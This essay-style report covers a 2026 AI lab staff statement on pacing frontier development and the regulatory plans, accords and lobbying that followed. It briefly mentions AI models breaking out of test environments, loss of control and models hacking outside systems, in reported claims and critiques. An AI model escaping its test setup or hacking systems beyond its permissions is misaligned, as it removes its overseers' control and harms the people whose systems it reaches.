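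Most of the 19 describe a general race or a future danger. Only three connect competition with weaker safety work today. Wolverton, a software engineer, thinks competition forces the labs "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Atwood writes that safety gets brief attention before everyone returns to the race. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, has seen the relentless pace pressure labs "to cut corners on safety", though he doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. None of the three names a specific launch, test or safeguard, so their comments support the claim that competition weakens safety but don't document a case.

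Of the four who want binding rules, Surraco is the clearest, calling for "binding regulatory oversight" of development and deployment now. An anonymous Meta employee wants governments to legislate against AI-powered attacks on hospitals and schools. Gargi wants rules modeled on the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and Moore wants any slowdown to be international and enforceable. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI comes close, asking for stronger transparency about training and internal use, but he doesn't say whether the law should require it.

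Four out of 70 is a poor measure of support for regulation, because the signatories were commenting on a statement about pacing and nobody had asked them about other laws.

Some signers endorsed the statement despite doubts about government. Achiam hopes the tools "will not be expansive or excessive". Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI describes his endorsement as conflicted because he distrusts how any government might use such powerful technology. Drago and Brandon Houghton, another OpenAI employee, worry about power more broadly. Houghton gives the example of a rule that covers only public models. Companies could then keep their best systems private and available to a select few, which would slow public access without slowing development.

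Alex Zhao considers an arms race with China a much larger threat than rivalry among American labs. He thinks those labs could coordinate fairly easily. Moore wants the US to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Two Google engineers mention China as a possible partner. One of them, Michael Thiessen, writes that China has shown a desire to work together on safety.

The signatories also disagree about slowing down. Gao, Luke Bennett of Anthropic and at least two others want an actual slowdown. Song thinks the world may never need one. She and Danny Sawyer of Google warn that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

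### Safety staff among the signatories

At least 34 named signatories have safety, alignment or preparedness in their job titles. They include Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind; Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. The number of safety staff who signed is certainly higher, because many signatories gave only their employer or the title "Member of Technical Staff". Jan Leike, who used to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, is listed only as "Anthropic". As with the letter on SB 1047, the share of the companies' safety staff who signed is unknown.

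Eight of the 70 commenters have titles that clearly refer to safety, alignment, oversight or evaluations. One of the eight, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, blames competition, compared with 18 of the other 62 commenters (29%). Eight people are too few to conclude that safety staff blame competition less often. If they were as likely to do so as the other commenters, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance that at most one of the eight would.

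Six of the eight write about whether safeguards can keep up with AI. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says that safety teams "have to sprint" to prevent new risks every few months and will eventually face problems that take longer to solve. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, thinks the means of controlling superhuman AI are not on track to be ready. Zachary Kenton of Google wants time to develop better methods of oversight. Of the eight, only Gargi favours binding rules, and his job title, "Trust & Safety", usually refers to protecting a platform's users rather than to work on catastrophic risk.

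The safety staff who commented want more time, and most do not say how governments should provide it. They might accept any arrangement that reliably slowed every developer, whether a treaty, a law or an agreement among the companies.

### Whether the wording is too weak

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause, and Mowshowitz quotes and answers much of his criticism. Soares thinks the opening badly understates the danger. He says experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it could bring.

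Soares also objects to the remedies the signatories list. He thinks the terms "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound solvable by ordinary engineering, but he considers human security measures futile once AI is rapidly improving itself. The phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from models that break out of their test environments to machines that replace humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research "accelerates out of control".

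Mowshowitz agrees with much of this and prefers Soares's sentence, but thinks many fewer people would have signed a statement that said "stop". He credits the organisers with three choices that widened support: they asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not name the worst outcomes. He thinks they mentioned the government's existing monitoring of new models to win over the White House. He adds that security and oversight help a little, even if they are not enough.

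They disagree mainly about the purpose of such a statement. Vague wording defeats a statement meant to tell the public how dangerous AI is, but wording matters less than the number of signatures if the aim is to show governments and rival companies that many insiders would support coordination. The comments suggest that some signatories would have accepted stronger wording and that others, including Sawyer and Achiam, might well have refused. Soares himself called the statement progress and was glad it existed.

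Tim Fist, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz also discusses, objects that the signatories specify no intervention and offer no evidence that would convince a sceptical legislator. He wants the government to begin by improving its ability to monitor AI and enforcing controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz supports both steps but thinks diplomacy must also start early because it takes time.

### Whether it serves the large companies

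The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists other criticisms that appeared within days: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, and asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. It says all of them have merit, but finds it encouraging that the argument is happening.

Those who suspect regulatory capture can point to OpenAI's part in wording the statement and to the executives at the top of the list of signatories. A limit on the most advanced research could keep today's leading companies ahead. Four days before the statement was published, 235 companies, led by Microsoft, had signed a separate letter defending models with downloadable weights. According to Willison, they warned that restricting advanced AI to a few closed models weakens competition. OpenAI later signed that letter, so it supported both open models and a means of pacing frontier development.

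The reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that the request covers only the frontier of automated AI research, where few small companies work, and creates no licence or fee that a startup would have to pay. This is only a partial answer, because the effect on small companies depends on the rules that governments eventually write. Fist recommends focusing on the most advanced development and on severe, irreversible harm, without disadvantaging the labs that take safety seriously. Krisciunas declared himself "firmly opposed to regulatory capture" when he signed, so he, at least, did not think the statement asked for it.

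The signatories say in their fifth step that companies don't simply stop because a developer that stopped alone would fall behind. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both mention another obstacle, antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If five companies privately agreed to delay their next models, a regulator might treat the deal as collusion against customers. The government, unlike the companies, could remove that risk. Still, neither obstacle prevents a developer from pausing briefly on its own, as OpenAI did that summer.

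### Whether slowing down helps China

In June, before the statement appeared, former White House "AI czar" David Sacks warned that overregulation could cause the US to lose its lead over China, which he estimated at six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the lead would shrink.

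But that objection applies to slowing down alone, which the signatories wanted to avoid by asking for an international effort. Nolan reports that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with limits on both sides and inspections to enforce them. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends raising the idea at the two countries' talks that September. The objection partly applies again if China refuses to take part or cheats, or if American politicians use the new tools at home without waiting for a deal.

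mtslive, in *America First*, raises another possibility. People who fear China's progress sometimes also claim that it comes from copying public American models. If so, slowing the American models might slow both countries without a treaty.

Suppose Chinese companies match each American advance six months later by copying it. If American progress slows by half, they stay six months behind, and the whole field advances at half speed. If American companies stop completely, Chinese companies catch up after six months and then have nothing left to copy. The argument therefore works better for slowing down than for stopping. It works only if Chinese companies can't make much progress independently.

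President Trump has not accepted either reply. Romoser and colleagues report that in September he said "whoever wins AI wins" and dismissed some of the warnings as being about "things that won't happen". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The signatories had made their only request to Trump's government, and he showed little interest in granting it. A reader of Mowshowitz's post had predicted this in July, arguing that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers and that physicists had little influence over nuclear policy. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, answered that credible public signals make it politically easier for officials to act.

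### What staff have done since

Jacob Coxon was one of two signatories who went further in September. He resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives his time at the lab as three years in its headline, but Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been there for four months. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI.

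Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He had only four months in which to notice a skipped test, but he gave up shares in order to criticise the company, so he had little reason to protect it.

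Sacks and others in Silicon Valley accused Coxon of coordinating with nonprofits that want government controls on AI. Coxon said he had acted alone. Even if he had received help, that would not affect what he reported about Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing its alignment methods, had also signed in July. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger was still working at the company, which suggests that some of its senior safety staff can criticise it openly.

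Days later the heads of several leading developers said they too supported a coordinated slowdown, which is more than their employees had asked for in July. Staff do not appear to have issued a second joint statement or organised a refusal to work before early December.

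## What the companies themselves ask of governments

Between 10 June and 14 July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for governing the most capable AI models. All three wanted outsiders to test these models, which is more than employees asked for in the staff statement two weeks later. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* calls the three plans "remarkably similar". But they differ on whether anyone could stop a company from releasing a model, which is the point that matters most to a company in a race.

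### Three plans and a conditional pause

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration before they can carry passengers. He wants qualified third parties to test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

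Anthropic (2026) published a longer framework with the essay. The rules would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. An agency could act if a company's outside evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. So a company that gave testers one week because a rival was about to launch might have to pay a fine or stop releasing new models until it fixed the problem.

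The framework is more tentative about blocking models than the essay is. Anthropic offers lawmakers several options, one of which would require the agency to sue the developer and persuade a court.

Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set standards and assess risks in the Financial Times on 1 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. Losing access would hurt a company that depends on American models, but not a developer that builds its own. SiliconANGLE notes that Altman left open how the rules would be enforced, and that inspectors can examine a nuclear enrichment plant far more easily than a training run.

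Altman wrote that the forum could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". He was describing the industry in general, but families are suing his own company, OpenAI, over a launch they say it rushed to beat Google. OpenAI had also published a governance proposal in early June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the proposal would not let an outside evaluator block a release.

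Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, wherever it came from, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

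Fortune (2026) and Axios report that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised this plan. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal within three days. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). By early August, however, he had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive.

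Anthropic had already gone further in one respect. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The company expected to slow down or pause itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It admits that nobody can yet check whether they have. Companies can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and a company that secretly carried on might take the lead.

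| Plan | Would it bind developers? | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause, 4 June | Only if rivals verifiably joined | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's testing law, 10 June | Yes | A US agency, directly or through the courts |
| Altman's forum, 1 July | Only as a condition of access | Not settled |
| Hassabis's standards body, 14 July | Not at first, but later for the US market | The body, under federal oversight |

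Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic had made "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). A promise that depends on a system nobody has built is easy to make, but a company that truly feared both the danger and its rivals would attach the same condition.

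### How the employers compare with their staff

The Anthropic employees who signed the staff statement in July asked for something close to what their company had published on pacing eight weeks earlier.

Some of the staff supported mandatory testing about two years before the companies did. In September 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly backed SB 1047, which OpenAI and Google opposed. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei recalls having "mixed feelings" about the bill. He argues that nobody then knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. Amodei thinks this changed with Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability showed that the risks had arrived.

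The timing may also reflect self-interest. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the release of another. Executives who expect regulation anyway have good reason to propose rules they can accept.

### The executive order and the accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the executive order of 2 June as an attempt to promote innovation, reduce burdensome regulation and protect information systems from attack. Officials then spent two months writing a framework that lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Amodei welcomed the order but wanted testing to be mandatory.

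The largest developers accepted the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the administration did not publish it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and limits access by the developer's own employees during the review. That would make it one of the few measures to restrict internal use before release, although a developer can avoid the restriction by not volunteering.

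On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that developers of frontier models should set up:

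1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the faults they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the faults.

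The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Suppose an auditor tells the board committee that a filter against biological weapons fails one time in ten, and the company wants to launch within days to get ahead of a rival. If the committee allows the launch, the company has broken its word, but the accord provides no fine and gives no official the power to intervene.

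OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside testers and had board committees responsible for safety, so little in the accord was probably new to them. Its internal checks also depend on managers heeding warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

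Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, by then an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows both readings, because the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In a September poll of Americans reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good.

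### What happened in Congress

On the day of the accord, a Republican senator blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The bill was brought up under a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects, so its defeat doesn't show how a full vote would have gone.

Earlier that month, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with Trump and the executives that day and promised "steady hands" but no legislation,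 according to *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026).

Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It was also weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June.

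| | Anthropic's June framework | Leaked October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Government should explore licensing them | No licence needed |
| Blocking a model | An agency could act on several listed violations, perhaps through a court | The government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with an equally strong federal law | Would override some of them |

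Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The contrast with its June position is still awkward. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, asked for powers "beyond" those in existing proposals in Congress. The company may have softened its demands to win votes in a Congress that had just failed to pass anything. It may also have wanted less than it had asked for in public.

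### Where the political money went

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. OpenAI nevertheless expressed support for the act after the governor signed it.

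Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his June essay Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and job losses.

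The Brockmans donated personally and may have had reasons unrelated to safety rules, such as Trump's support for building data centres. But their donations make it harder to take Altman's call for oversight as the settled view of OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's spending matches its public statements more closely. It shows that the company wants regulation enough to spend money campaigning for it, but not whether the reason is public safety or commercial advantage.

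### The case for regulatory capture

When Amodei published his plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The accusation rests on four premises:

1. Safety rules cost small developers more, relative to their size, than large ones.
2. Large developers have the most influence over what the rules say.
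3. The rules will therefore make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up.
4. Large developers ask for the rules for this reason.

Regulation would plausibly burden the leading AI companies less than their smaller competitors. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated approval process requires. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion, but 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue. Anthropic and Hassabis would exempt smaller or less advanced developers. This would protect universities and new startups, but a challenger would still face the costs just as it became large enough to threaten the leaders.

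Good evidence supports the second premise. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when the White House discussed its framework in August. The standards body Hassabis proposes would get most of its money from the industry and would at first consult the leading developers when designing its tests. His proposal includes some protection, since the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the body would later write its own secret tests.

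It is less clear that the rules would hold smaller rivals back. Some smaller and open-source developers complain that the White House framework could push customers towards closed, "government-approved" models. The framework apparently leaves out models with downloadable weights, so their makers would face no review but might also be unable to get approval. Companies that work with such models were unsure whether they could submit one. Other observers think leaving these models out helps companies that are catching up by giving them fewer obstacles. Publishing the criteria and letting any developer apply would address much of the complaint without weakening the tests.

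Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release downloadable models nearly as capable as the best American ones, so the exemption also applies to some of the large companies' most serious competitors. A rule designed mainly to protect OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have covered those competitors.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, objects to what he calls a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, also condemned the secrecy. They disagree about how much regulation there should be, but both oppose letting a few companies and officials decide it in private.

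The fourth premise does not follow from the other three. A rule can benefit large companies, the public, or both, whatever the companies' reasons for supporting it. Aircraft certification, for example, is expensive enough to discourage new manufacturers, and it also makes flying safer. To decide whether a law is worth having, lawmakers need to know what it would do. The companies' motives are only a reason to check the details more carefully.

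### Why a company might want to be bound

Suppose three extra months of testing would cut a developer's expected losses from accidents by $200 million. If it waits alone, it loses $1 billion in sales to its rivals. If every developer waits, it loses only $100 million, because customers can't switch to a rival that released sooner.

| | Sales lost | Accident losses avoided | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
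| It waits alone | $1 billion | $200 million | Loses $800 million |
| Every developer waits | $100 million | $200 million | Gains $100 million |

This developer would launch without the extra tests and also lobby for a law requiring them. It would gain from the law even if it had no smaller rivals.

Two leading developers also say that competition makes caution harder. Hassabis writes that developers are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and are not giving themselves the time they need. Anthropic warns that without global coordination, companies will have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure. They may be right, but the claim is also convenient for them, because it shifts some of the blame for any carelessness from the companies to the governments that failed to restrain them.

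The benefit depends on whether the law binds the rivals that customers could switch to. If it covered American developers but customers could switch to a Chinese one, the developer in the example might lose $600 million in sales instead of $100 million, and it would oppose the law. Hassabis's plan partly addresses this by applying to foreign models deployed in the United States, but it would not stop a Chinese company from winning customers elsewhere.

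### How to tell the motives apart

A company would publish essays in favour of regulation whether it wanted to shut out small rivals or restrain its largest ones. A company that mainly wants to avoid strict laws might do the same, then offer voluntary measures. The details each company fights for should show its motives more clearly than its essays do.

| Detail of the law | Wants to shut out small rivals | Wants to restrain large rivals | Wants to avoid strict laws |
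|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for small developers | Resists it | Accepts it | Doesn't much care |
| Fines that grow with revenue | Prefers fixed fines | Accepts them | Resists them |
| Power to block a release | Accepts it if approval is expensive | Wants it, for all leading developers | Resists it |

Anthropic's June framework fits the middle column best. It exempts small developers, ties fines to revenue, and includes a power to block models that would apply to Anthropic itself. The October draft made that power much harder to use, which brings it closer to the last column. OpenAI's June proposal, with an evaluator that can't stop a release, also fits the last column, though Altman's praise for Hassabis's plan doesn't fit it. Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models and eventually require frontier models to pass evaluation, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation.

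Companies risk little by making public proposals, so records of what they ask for in private would be better evidence. American lobbying disclosures name the bills a company lobbied on but usually don't show which side it took. Emails to congressional staff would show that, as would successive drafts of a bill with the company's changes marked. The leaked Anthropic bill is valuable because it is a private record of this kind, although one draft can't show whether the company preferred the weaker terms or thought it couldn't get stronger ones.

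Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, backed SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. He had already risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise the company, so a wish to protect it from small competitors can't explain his support. His case shows that people who have worked in the industry can want binding rules because of the danger, but it doesn't tell us much about why their former employers want them.

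Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill after the Senate blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so companies may soon have to take a position on a bill they did not write. If a developer lobbied for mandatory reviews that would delay its own releases, that would be much stronger evidence of its sincerity than signing the accord was.
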